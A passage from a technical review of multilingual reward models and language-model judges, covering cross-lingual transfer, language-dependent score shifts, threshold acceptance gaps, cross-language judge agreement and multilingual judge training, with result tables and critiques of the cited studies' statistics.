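The data for a small version of this test already exist. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, based on prompts from real users and judged by people fluent in the language. About 2,400 are in Chinese and 800 in Korean, so the English set of 86,000 would have to be cut to match. An easier check would be to translate the English training data into Chinese and back, then train on the result. This would probably overstate the damage, because the text is translated twice.

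The test answers should be original text too, because translation can affect judges' choices. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of a human-written text and a version that had gone through machine translation. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages, showed every pair in both orders, and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o's preference for the machine version was small in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones. It was also stronger when the machine version was closer to English in a model's internal representations. A translated test might therefore overstate how well an English-trained reward model performs. But reward models trained on translations also have an advantage, because the test is written in the same style as their training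 data, so the net effect is unclear.

### Ratings collected in each language

Wu and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that reward models can transfer, and their data avoid much of this problem. For summarisation, they used human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they used the English, Spanish and Russian parts of OpenAssistant. They trained a reward model on each language's own ratings and applied it to the others, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

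Speakers of English and Spanish then compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. These are the results for Spanish answers:

| Task and method | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-N | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Dialogue, best-of-N | 52.0% | 56.4% |

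For summaries, the English reward model clearly helped about as much as the Spanish one. For dialogue, it may not have helped at all. Each best-of-N figure rests on about 100 comparisons, so the 52.0% from human judges is indistinguishable from no improvement. Google's PaLM-2-L, as judge, gave the same combination 65.0%, which is a reason not to rely on model judges alone. The highest human figure in the study, 71.4%, was for English dialogue with a Spanish reward model.

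Wu and colleagues also trained reward models on machine-translated ratings, so their appendix allows a comparison that Hong and colleagues' experiment does not. The figures below are win rates, as judged by PaLM-2-L, for summaries chosen from 64 samples.

| Language of the summaries | English ratings, used directly | English ratings, translated first | Ratings made in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
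| German | 56.4% | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 63.3% | 62.4% |
| Russian | 70.7% | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Turkish | 67.2% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Vietnamese | 63.1% | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

Translating the English ratings before training lowers scores by 6 points on average, and by 10 in Vietnamese. But ratings made in the target language itself work hardly better than the translated ones, so translation damage is probably not the only reason English does well. The English set was also larger, with 14,031 ratings against 7,679 to 8,741 for the other languages, and the researchers suggest that its annotators may have been better. The drop from translation also looks smaller in their full results. Across all 30 combinations of two different languages, direct transfer averaged 58.8% and training on translated ratings averaged 57.5%.

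Wu and colleagues offer another explanation. A Spanish reward model may learn to favour certain Spanish words regardless of answer quality, so selecting Spanish answers by its scores rewards those words. An English reward model's biases are towards English words, which rarely appear in Spanish answers. In support, they found that a simple word-counting formula predicts a reward model's scores better in its own language than in others, but the difference is very small (65% of the variation explained, compared with 63%). If this explanation is right, non-English reward models should also do better than the English one on English summaries. The PaLM-2-L results on English summaries are mixed. The Vietnamese reward model was the best choice for reinforcement learning, but the English one was best for best-of-N.

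More surprisingly, the English reward model predicted human raters' judgments less accurately than reward models trained in the language being tested. In separating good from bad summaries in the five other languages, it was right 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% for the same-language models. Some of this gap may come from score levels, because sorting single summaries into good and bad requires a threshold as well as a ranking. On pairs of Spanish dialogue answers, which test only ranking, the English reward model scored 68.4% and the Spanish one 67.8%. However, a rule based only on which answer was longer scored 68.1%.

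### How much accuracy drops outside English

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested more than 20 existing reward models and judges in 23 languages to measure how much worse they perform than in English. They translated RewardBench with Google Translate, had people review the translations, and removed items that were badly translated or made sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some programming tasks that machine translation handled poorly. About 2,870 items remained per language, half of them reasoning items.

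Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then chose between the two responses for a sample of items. At first they agreed with the original English label 80% to 87% of the time. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after revisions, which included discussing disagreements with the annotators and changing some labels, mostly on safety items where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer. The final figures are therefore not an independent check of the translations. The other 20 languages had no such comparison.

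Every model did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Language-model judges lost about 3 points on average and 6 at most. Ordinary reward models and language models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as reward scores, lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 at worst. One of the best ordinary reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in all the languages.

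Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 2 points on reasoning and about 6 in each of the other categories. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that reasoning transfers best, although both tests contain the same programming problems and the same boxed answers.

Some of the measured loss comes from the translations rather than the reward models. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 3 points. GPT-4o also scored lower on Hong and colleagues' Chinese translation of RewardBench (72.1%) than on the Chinese part of M-RewardBench (79.8%). Translation quality may account for only part of that gap, because the two tests select and weight their items differently.

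### Newer reward models and judges

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested newer models on M-RewardBench.

| Model | Average over 23 languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a judge | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge (2024 result) | 83.5% |
| Best ordinary reward model in 2024 | 76.2% |

The Skywork model matters most here because its preference training was entirely in English, although its underlying language model is multilingual. It scores between 90.2% and 91.3% in six western European languages, which implies an average of about 87% in the other 17. Evidently, a reward model trained on English preferences can rank translated answers well in many languages. But scores this high are near the limit of what the test can measure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had already dismissed the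 English RewardBench as too easy for the best models, some of which exceed 95%, and M-RewardBench inherits its faults.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott then used the Skywork model to train two language models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. Each model generated 64 answers per prompt in seven European languages. For every prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, and trained on the pairs with DPO. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained EuroLLM beat its earlier version in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and aya-3B did so in 55.5% to 66.3%. The gains were smaller with Magistral as the judge, and aya-3B fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each separately. All of these languages use the Latin alphabet, and the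 study had no human evaluation.

English preferences probably help a language model less in languages it knows poorly. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that preferences learned in English improved training in most of the languages tested, but the benefit depended heavily on the model's initial proficiency. M-RewardBench provides little evidence on this because it includes no language with as little available text as Swahili or Yoruba.

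In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) added Bengali and Kazakh, for a total of 25 languages including English. They tested how well 22 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, chose the better of two answers about an image. Gemini-3-Pro translated the material, and a person checked translations that scored poorly on automatic quality measures. On the general part of the test, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Claude-4.5-Haiku's scores varied more, at 54.6% in English, 58.7% in Greek and 51.9% in Kazakh.

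Laskar and colleagues describe some of the cheaper models as collapsing in other languages despite strong English results. Their figures don't support this for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which averaged 40.8% across the languages and scored 40.2% in English. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. This model's problem is with the judging task itself, which an English-only test would have revealed.

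## Scoring answers: the same text rated in 23 languages

A reward model can rank Hindi answers correctly and still score them all higher than the English originals. Zhou and colleagues looked for such shifts using English RewardBench items and their M-RewardBench translations into 22 other languages. They took 100 prompts from each of the four categories, kept only the worse of each prompt's two responses, and had eight evaluators score these responses in every language. They left out the better responses because those tend to score near the top of the scale, which would hide differences between languages.

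Four of the evaluators were prompted judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. Their prompt was in the language being tested and didn't define a 2 or a 4 on the five-point scale. The other four were reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: URM, BTRM and two from the Skywork series. Each reward model has its own scale, so the researchers standardised the scores before averaging them.

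### Higher scores in languages with less text

Here are the averages over all four categories for nine of the languages.

| Language | Four judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | +0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
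| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the judges' scores shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 points, though individual judges can vary more. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight evaluators trained specifically to evaluate in many languages, gave the chat responses an average of 2.59 in Italian and 3.75 in Hindi.

The reward models tend to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl pages is −0.81, where −1 would be a perfectly inverse ranking. The association is weaker for the judges. The researchers class 17 of the 23 languages as high-resource and the other six as mid-resource. Indonesian is an exception to the trend, because it is mid-resource but its reward scores are nearly as low as those of English. None of the 23 languages is low-resource, so it is unclear whether the trend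 would continue in languages with as little text as Swahili or reverse once an evaluator can barely process the text.

Roughly the same languages score highest and lowest across evaluators, but the size of the shifts differs. The language averages of two Llama-based reward models correlate at 0.59, and for some other pairs of evaluators the correlation is close to zero. A developer therefore can't use the shifts measured in one reward model to correct another.

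### One threshold for every language

As in the egg example, such shifts don't affect pairwise accuracy but do affect what passes a threshold. Treat a score as the quality of response x plus a shift for language ℓ:

r(x, ℓ) = q(x) + b(ℓ)

The shift b(ℓ) cancels when comparing responses in the same language, but it changes which responses pass a fixed threshold T. A response passes if q(x) + b(ℓ) > T, so a positive shift lets responses with a lower q(x) pass. Suppose the scores in two languages are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between the averages accepts 69% of responses in the higher-scoring language and 31% in the other, even if pairwise accuracy is the same in both.

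Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for each evaluator and category, at the median of held-out scores. On safety items, the Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and accepted 23% of the responses. In Ukrainian, its accuracy was 87% and it accepted 67%. A ranking test would show only the 6-point difference in accuracy. Not all the accepted responses are harmful, because the worse response to a safety prompt is sometimes a needless refusal.

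One of their examples is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The reward model ranks the better answer first in both English and Ukrainian, but its score for the worse answer, which accepts the premise, rises from −4.51 in English to +3.57 in Ukrainian. The researchers say only the Ukrainian version passes the threshold. This seems inconsistent with the median safety scores they report for the same model, −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, because both versions would pass a threshold near those values.

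The difference between 23% and 67% is 44 points, but the paper gives a maximum of 43.0. That maximum is the gap on harder chat and appears to be an average over the four reward models. The 44 comes from a single model on safety items, where the average gap is 36.9. The largest gap for any one model may well be above 44. However, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 responses, and comparing the highest of 23 rates with the lowest exaggerates the gap somewhat.

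The researchers also tried a simple correction, subtracting from each score the difference between that language's average and the average over all languages. These are the acceptance gaps between the highest and lowest language, in percentage points.

| Category | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |

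Reasoning has the smallest gap, just as it had the smallest loss of ranking accuracy. A 20-point gap is still enough to distort a training set that a developer filters with one threshold.

Zhou and colleagues report that the correction removes 100% of the variation between language averages, which is guaranteed because the correction subtracts the differences between those averages. The smaller acceptance gaps are a real result, but the improvement is probably overstated because the researchers estimated the shifts from the same responses that they corrected. Some of the gap remains because languages also differ in the spread of their scores, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. Particular items also score unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounts for 18.8% of the remaining variation.

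The correction needs parallel data. If Hindi users asked harder questions than English users and got worse answers, their lower average score would reflect those worse answers, and subtracting it would hide the problem. The correction also amounts to a separate threshold for each language, so a filter has to identify the language first. This is unreliable when a text mixes languages, and the filter may apply the wrong threshold.

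Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and harder chat with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which they call frontier models, though neither is one any longer. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed between languages by up to 0.63 points, and its acceptance rates by up to 19.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, the differences reached 1.28 points and 32.7 percentage points, even though it reasoned before grading. The strongest current models might do better, but these results give no particular reason to assume so.

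### Uncertainty as an explanation

Language models usually perform worse in languages with less text, so one might expect lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator applies a looser standard when it is unsure what good text in a language looks like. They measured uncertainty as the total surprise of a response to the language model underlying each reward model:

NLL = −Σ log P(tⱼ | c, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

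Here c is the prompt and the t's are the response's tokens (words or fragments of words). A high NLL (negative log-likelihood) means that the model assigned the response a low probability. Languages with a higher average NLL tended to receive higher reward scores. The rank correlation is 0.81 with the four reward models pooled, but only 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models.

This measure may reflect little more than the number of tokens. Total surprise equals the number of tokens times the average surprise per token. For URM, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, the total is 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the averages per token are almost the same, at 33.97 and 33.52, so nearly all of the difference comes from Hebrew text splitting into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend the total as a measure of surprise at the same content in every language. But a reward model that gave higher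 scores to responses with more tokens would produce the same correlation. The averages per token are also suspiciously high. Random guessing among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an average surprise of about 11.8, and a working language model's average should be much lower.

Measures that don't use token probabilities give better support. For two of the judges, the researchers sampled five judgments of each response and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement received higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama. Among individual responses, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.19 and 0.24.

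The researchers then used regressions to test whether uncertainty accounts for the whole shift, predicting reward scores from NLL, from language, and from both together. The two most contrasting cases show how much the answer depends on the reward model and the category.

| Share of score variation explained by | NLL alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
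| Skywork (Llama), harder chat | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

Adding language to NLL significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, so NLL can't be the whole explanation. However, the regressions don't control for the quality of each response. The researchers could have done so by comparing each response with its translations, since the same items appear in every language.

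If uncertainty raised scores directly, more surprising responses should also score higher within a single language. On harder chat, BTRM scored such responses significantly higher in all 23 languages, while URM scored them significantly lower. On reasoning, the Gemma-based Skywork model scored more surprising solutions higher within every language, but the relationship reversed across languages, with a correlation of −0.66 between average NLL and average score. Uncertainty is therefore a weak explanation of the shift in reasoning scores, whatever its role in chat.

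### Whether translation changed the responses

Translation might also raise scores, because machine translation can make an awkward sentence smoother or an offensive one milder, and Zhou and colleagues scored the worse response of each pair. English, the only language whose text was not translated, has the lowest reward scores.

The paper's main safeguard is its incorrect description of M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate followed by human review, and they list the lack of a comparison with human-written translations as a limitation. Their native speakers judged only which of two responses was better and could have missed a change that improved both. The NLL figures are also inconclusive because they depend mostly on token counts.

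Still, translation explains the low English scores more easily than the differences among the other languages. The Hindi and Italian responses were translated from the same English text by the same system, yet the judges scored the Hindi ones half a point higher. To explain that gap, translation would have to improve responses more in Hindi than in Italian. It might, for example by obscuring more of their faults, but nobody has shown that it does.

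Researchers could help separate the two explanations by translating the Hindi responses back into English and scoring them again. If the scores stayed high, that would mean translation had changed the responses themselves, and if they fell to the level of the English originals, that would mean the higher scores came from the responses being in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often prefers machine-translated text to human writing. It tended to choose the machine version when that version was more predictable to a language model that had seen the English translation. This further complicates Zhou and colleagues' uncertainty explanation, in which less predictable text scores higher. Both could be true, because GPT-4o compared two texts in one language, whereas the uncertainty explanation concerns differences between languages. But if evaluators do reward predictable wording, predictable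 translations could account for part of the shift.

### Changing only the language of the response

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment the prompt and the response change language together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, kept the prompt in its original language and translated only the response. They used 100 questions about cultural common knowledge in each of ten languages and measured consistency as

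consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|)

Δ is the difference between a response's score in translation and its score in the prompt's language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as that difference grows. Equal scores give a consistency of 1.

Consistency varied widely between reward models and between prompt languages. Reward models that were better at picking culturally appropriate answers were generally more consistent, but all showed some language bias. One was relatively consistent with Chinese prompts, while two others favoured English. In a related test on Arabic, Chinese and Spanish items, the researchers compared superficial changes, such as translating or rephrasing the response, with changes to the cultural content. The weaker reward models' scores were more sensitive to the superficial changes.

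Low consistency is sometimes justified. A Korean answer to an Arabic question may be useless to the person who asked, so a reward model has good reason to score it lower. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. In the egg example, the Swahili scores were 1.4 higher than the English ones, which gives a consistency of 0.25 if k is 1. Dividing every score by ten would raise the consistency to 0.87 without changing any rankings. Comparing the consistency of different reward models is therefore fair only if their scores are on a common scale.

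### Choosing among solutions in several languages

Comparable scores matter most when solutions in different languages are compared directly. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) trained an outcome reward model for such comparisons. They had three language models solve GSM8K problems in eight languages, using Google translations, and marked each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer. The training set contained about 88,000 solutions, and half of those in each language were correct.

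In a test on MGSM, a language model wrote one solution per problem in each of the eight languages, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. For comparison, the reward model also picked from eight solutions in a single language.

| Language model | Eight languages, one solution each | One language, eight solutions (average) | English, eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 83.2% | 73.3% | 87.2% |
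| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 76.2% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 87.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4% | 81.3% | 92.8% |
| Phi-3 7B | 92.8% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.2% | 70.3% | 83.2% |

Rajaee and colleagues describe the gain from mixing languages, compared with using a single language, as up to 10 points. In these results it ranges from 6.9 to 13.3 points and averages 10. But eight English solutions worked better than a mixture for all six models, and mixing languages beat English only when there were few solutions. The single-language average is also low partly because of Thai, where Aya reached only 37.2%.

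Rajaee and colleagues argue that languages complement one another, because a model sometimes solves a problem in Japanese that it gets wrong in English. Sampling repeatedly in English seems to capture most of that benefit. With eight solutions per question, Qwen2.5 got at least one right on 96.4% of questions when the solutions were in different languages, and on 95.6% when they were all in English. Four of the six models did better on this measure with English alone. Sampling in several languages is more useful to someone who would otherwise sample only in Thai, if they can read a solution in another language. The researchers left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because language models do poorly in them.

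Choosing between solutions in different languages requires comparable scores because the shifts no longer cancel. A faulty solution wins whenever its language's advantage exceeds the difference in quality. In the egg example, the correct English solution scores 2.0 and the faulty Swahili one scores 1.9, so the correct solution wins. If the Swahili shift were 1.6 instead of 1.4, the faulty solution would score 2.1 and win.

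Rajaee and colleagues trained their reward model in a way that should reduce such shifts. They used cross-entropy on single solutions, which pushes the average predicted probability in each language towards the share of correct solutions in that language. That share was half in every language. A pairwise loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores.

In actual use, the share of correct solutions varies by language. In single attempts, Aya solves about 77% of the English questions and 20% of the Thai ones. Suppose an English and a Thai solution both score 0.8, which means the odds of being correct are 4 to 1 when half of all solutions are correct. Adjusting those odds for Aya's success rates gives the English solution a 93% chance of being correct and the Thai one about 50%, yet the reward model ranks them equally. Rajaee and colleagues don't report how often the reward model selected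 solutions in each language, so it is unclear how many errors this caused.

Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A language shift cancels if all the responses are in one language, but Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, put several languages in each group. Their reward is the similarity between a response and a reference answer. They found that even translations of the same text get different similarity scores depending on the pair of languages, so they corrected the reward:

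reward = s − λ(μ_pair − μ_all)

Here s is the raw similarity, μ_pair is the average similarity of equivalent texts in that pair of languages, μ_all is the average over all pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In one of the paper's examples, a Korean response scores higher than a Chinese one before correction (0.937 to 0.934) but lower afterwards (0.905 to 0.926).

With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method reached about 38% on a revised version of MGSM, compared with 32% for ordinary GRPO. Guo and colleagues report no run without the correction, so its share of that gain is unknown. Most of the gain also depended on a round of supervised training that taught the model to answer in a requested language; without it, accuracy was about 33%.

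## Language models as judges: agreement across languages and multilingual training

Even a judge that only marks answers right or wrong can change its verdict when an answer is translated. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often this happens. They prompted five general language models to judge parallel data in 25 languages, covering MGSM mathematics, questions about a passage (XQuAD), translation, summarisation and dialogue. The judge marked each answer correct or incorrect in one version of the test and graded it from 1 to 5 in the other. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would accept them all.

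### Agreement beyond chance

Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. They treated each language as a separate rater:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same item in two languages. Expected agreement is how often the verdicts would match by chance, given how often the judge uses each one. If a judge accepts 90% of answers and rejects 10% in each language, expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

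Suppose three judges each mark ten correct solutions in English, Korean and Swahili.

| Judge | Accuracy | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects one solution, the same one in every language | 90% | 100% | 82% | 1.00 |
| B rejects one solution per language, a different one each time | 90% | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |
| C accepts one solution, the same one in every language | 10% | 100% | 82% | 1.00 |

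Judges A and B are equally accurate, but their kappas differ widely. Judge C is perfectly consistent but wrong in 90% of cases. Readers therefore need to consider kappa together with accuracy.

### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3, but the 50 values in their main results have a mean of 0.21. They range from 0.03 (Aya Expanse grading mathematics) to 0.54 (GPT-4o marking summaries as correct or incorrect). Kappas were lower for grades than for simple verdicts, partly because kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement.

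These low values can mean quite different things. Because every answer was correct, a judge's accuracy a is also the share of answers it accepted, and the observed agreement follows from accuracy and kappa:

agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − κ)

The table applies this formula to the correct-or-incorrect verdicts on two of the tasks.

| Judge | XQuAD: accuracy, kappa | XQuAD: agreement | MGSM: accuracy, kappa | MGSM: agreement |
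|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92%, 0.37 | 91% | 85%, 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98%, 0.14 | 96% | 75%, 0.19 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93%, 0.36 | 92% | 76%, 0.26 | 73% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 97%, 0.30 | 96% | 56%, 0.19 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79%, 0.07 | 69% | 64%, 0.10 | 59% |

On XQuAD, GPT-3.5's verdicts match across languages more often than GPT-4o's, but its kappa is much lower because it rejects so few answers that nearly all of its agreement would be expected by chance. On mathematics, the verdicts really are inconsistent. Llama 3.3's verdicts on the same answer in two languages match 59% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance.

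Judgments in European languages agreed best with those in English. On XQuAD, the kappa between judgments in English and those in Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, depending on the judge. The kappa between Llama 3.3's judgments of mathematics in English and in Telugu was 0.002.

Neither larger models nor multilingual tuning reliably helped. Kappa showed no steady trend across versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translation the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse, a model tuned for multilingual use, did no better overall than Qwen2.5-72B. This is fairly weak evidence against multilingual tuning because the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the same model before and after multilingual training.

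Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among the three open-weight judges, but they compare the vote only with the least consistent of the three. The vote beat the most consistent judge in just two of ten comparisons.

The larger limitation is that the experiment gave the judges no wrong answers. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether any of these models would reject the faulty egg solution in Swahili.

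### Using disagreement to revise a verdict

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, corrected this by pairing each question with a right or a wrong answer at random, so guessing scores 50%. They also tried to make use of the disagreement. Their method does not train the judge or change its weights:

1. The judge translates the question and answer into several other languages, usually four.
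2. It judges each version separately, giving a verdict and a reason.
3. The researchers calculate the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If it is above 0.8, the process stops. With four versions, this requires unanimity, because a three-to-one split gives only 0.5.
4. Otherwise the judge sees all the earlier verdicts and reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds.

The comparison below uses Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and includes a control in which it reconsidered its verdict in the original language only. The figures are accuracy, with kappa in brackets.

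| Test | First verdict | Reconsidered in one language | Reconsidered across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% (0.40) | 60.7% (0.42) | 63.4% (0.45) |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% (0.22) | 68.8% (0.29) | 72.9% (0.39) |
| Wino-X-Mt (a variant of Wino-X) | 49.0% (0.26) | 49.0% (0.22) | 50.4% (0.32) |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% (0.24) | 75.6% (0.21) | 78.8% (0.32) |
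| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% (0.20) | 63.5% (0.20) | 63.9% (0.22) |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% (0.55) | 58.5% (0.50) | 60.3% (0.57) |

Reconsidering across languages gave the best accuracy on every test, though on MMLU-ProX more than half of the gain came from reconsidering itself rather than from doing so across languages. Stronger judges also improved. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 85.5% to 88.6% on XCOPA.

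Accuracy and kappa did not always rise together. On Wino-X-Mt, comparing languages raised kappa from 0.26 to 0.32, but accuracy stayed at chance. On MMLU-ProX, reconsidering in one language made the judge more accurate but less consistent. When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds on XCOPA, kappa kept rising while accuracy fell. Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself across languages could therefore produce one that makes the same mistakes in every language.

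Fu and Lu argue that different languages contribute different correct verdicts. They show that judging in several languages produces at least one correct verdict more often than judging several times in one language. This is weak evidence when there are only two possible verdicts, because whenever two languages disagree, one of them must be right. A judge that tossed a coin in each of four languages would get at least one verdict right 94% of the time.

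Their figures on changed verdicts are more convincing. Where the languages had mostly agreed, the judge changed 5.7% of its verdicts, and only about half of those changes were corrections. Where the languages had disagreed more, it changed about 18%, and between two thirds and three quarters of those changes were corrections. Disagreement between languages is therefore a useful sign that a verdict should be rechecked.

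The kappas themselves are harder to trust. GPT-4.1's first verdicts on XStoryCloze were 94.6% accurate. Yes-or-no verdicts in two languages can differ only if one of them is wrong, so they must have agreed on at least 89% of items. With half of the judged answers correct, that implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29. They may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right instead of from the verdict itself. The changes in kappa are probably still informative, but the levels are not comparable with ordinary kappas.

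### Training one judge on 72 languages

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) provides the before-and-after comparison that Fu and Liu's experiment lacks. Its judge, mR3, reads a rubric and one or two responses, writes out its reasoning, and gives a short explanation and a verdict. The researchers built it from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

To build the training data, the researchers started with more than 3 million public examples with known verdicts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judged them under three conditions: with instructions and reasoning in English, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the language of the example. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were right. They then dropped examples that the smaller gpt-oss-20b judged correctly in all five attempts, and selected 100,000 of the remaining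 441,199. They trained the Qwen3 models to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and verdicts.

The coverage of 72 languages is mostly nominal. The eight best-resourced languages account for 61% of the examples, while the 21 least-resourced have 33 examples in total. About half of the data concerns safety, and 2% comes from a mathematics dataset.

The table compares the 14-billion-parameter version with the model it started from, its teacher, and R3, an earlier judge built from the same Qwen3 model and trained only on English data. MM-Eval covers 18 languages, and IndoPref contains Indonesian answers rated by people.

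| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3, English training | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, multilingual training | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the teacher | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

English training improved the judge in English but not in other languages. Multilingual training improved it in English and other languages, but by only 1 to 2 points. R3 was trained on about 4,000 examples and mR3 on 100,000, so language isn't the only difference between them. The narrow lead over the teacher means little, because the researchers reported the best of three training epochs. They measured accuracy, not agreement between languages, so the results don't show whether multilingual training raises kappa.

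Their results cast doubt on many judges' high reasoning scores on M-RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had trained a 49-billion-parameter judge, Nemotron-Multilingual, on 13 languages. It scored 95.8% on the reasoning part of M-RewardBench but 38.3% on the reasoning part of MM-Eval, which is worse than guessing. RM-R1-32B, which was trained in English, scored 97.1% and 65.9%, and mR3 scored 96.4% and 90.2%. A judge could score below 50% because it systematically prefers wrong solutions or because many of its verdicts are unusable. M-RewardBench barely distinguishes these three judges, even though their reasoning scores on MM-Eval are far apart. This fits the suspicion that formatting gives away many of M-RewardBench's answers.

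Anugraha and colleagues then used mR3 and Nemotron-Multilingual to choose preference pairs for training a larger Qwen3 model with DPO. On competition mathematics in 55 languages, the model's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.9% with mR3 and to 63.4% with Nemotron-Multilingual. In chat, its win rate against GPT-4.1-mini over 23 languages rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with Nemotron-Multilingual. Even training with the judge that did so badly on MM-Eval's reasoning items improved the model's mathematics, another case of benchmark accuracy predicting training results poorly.

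### The language of the judge's reasoning

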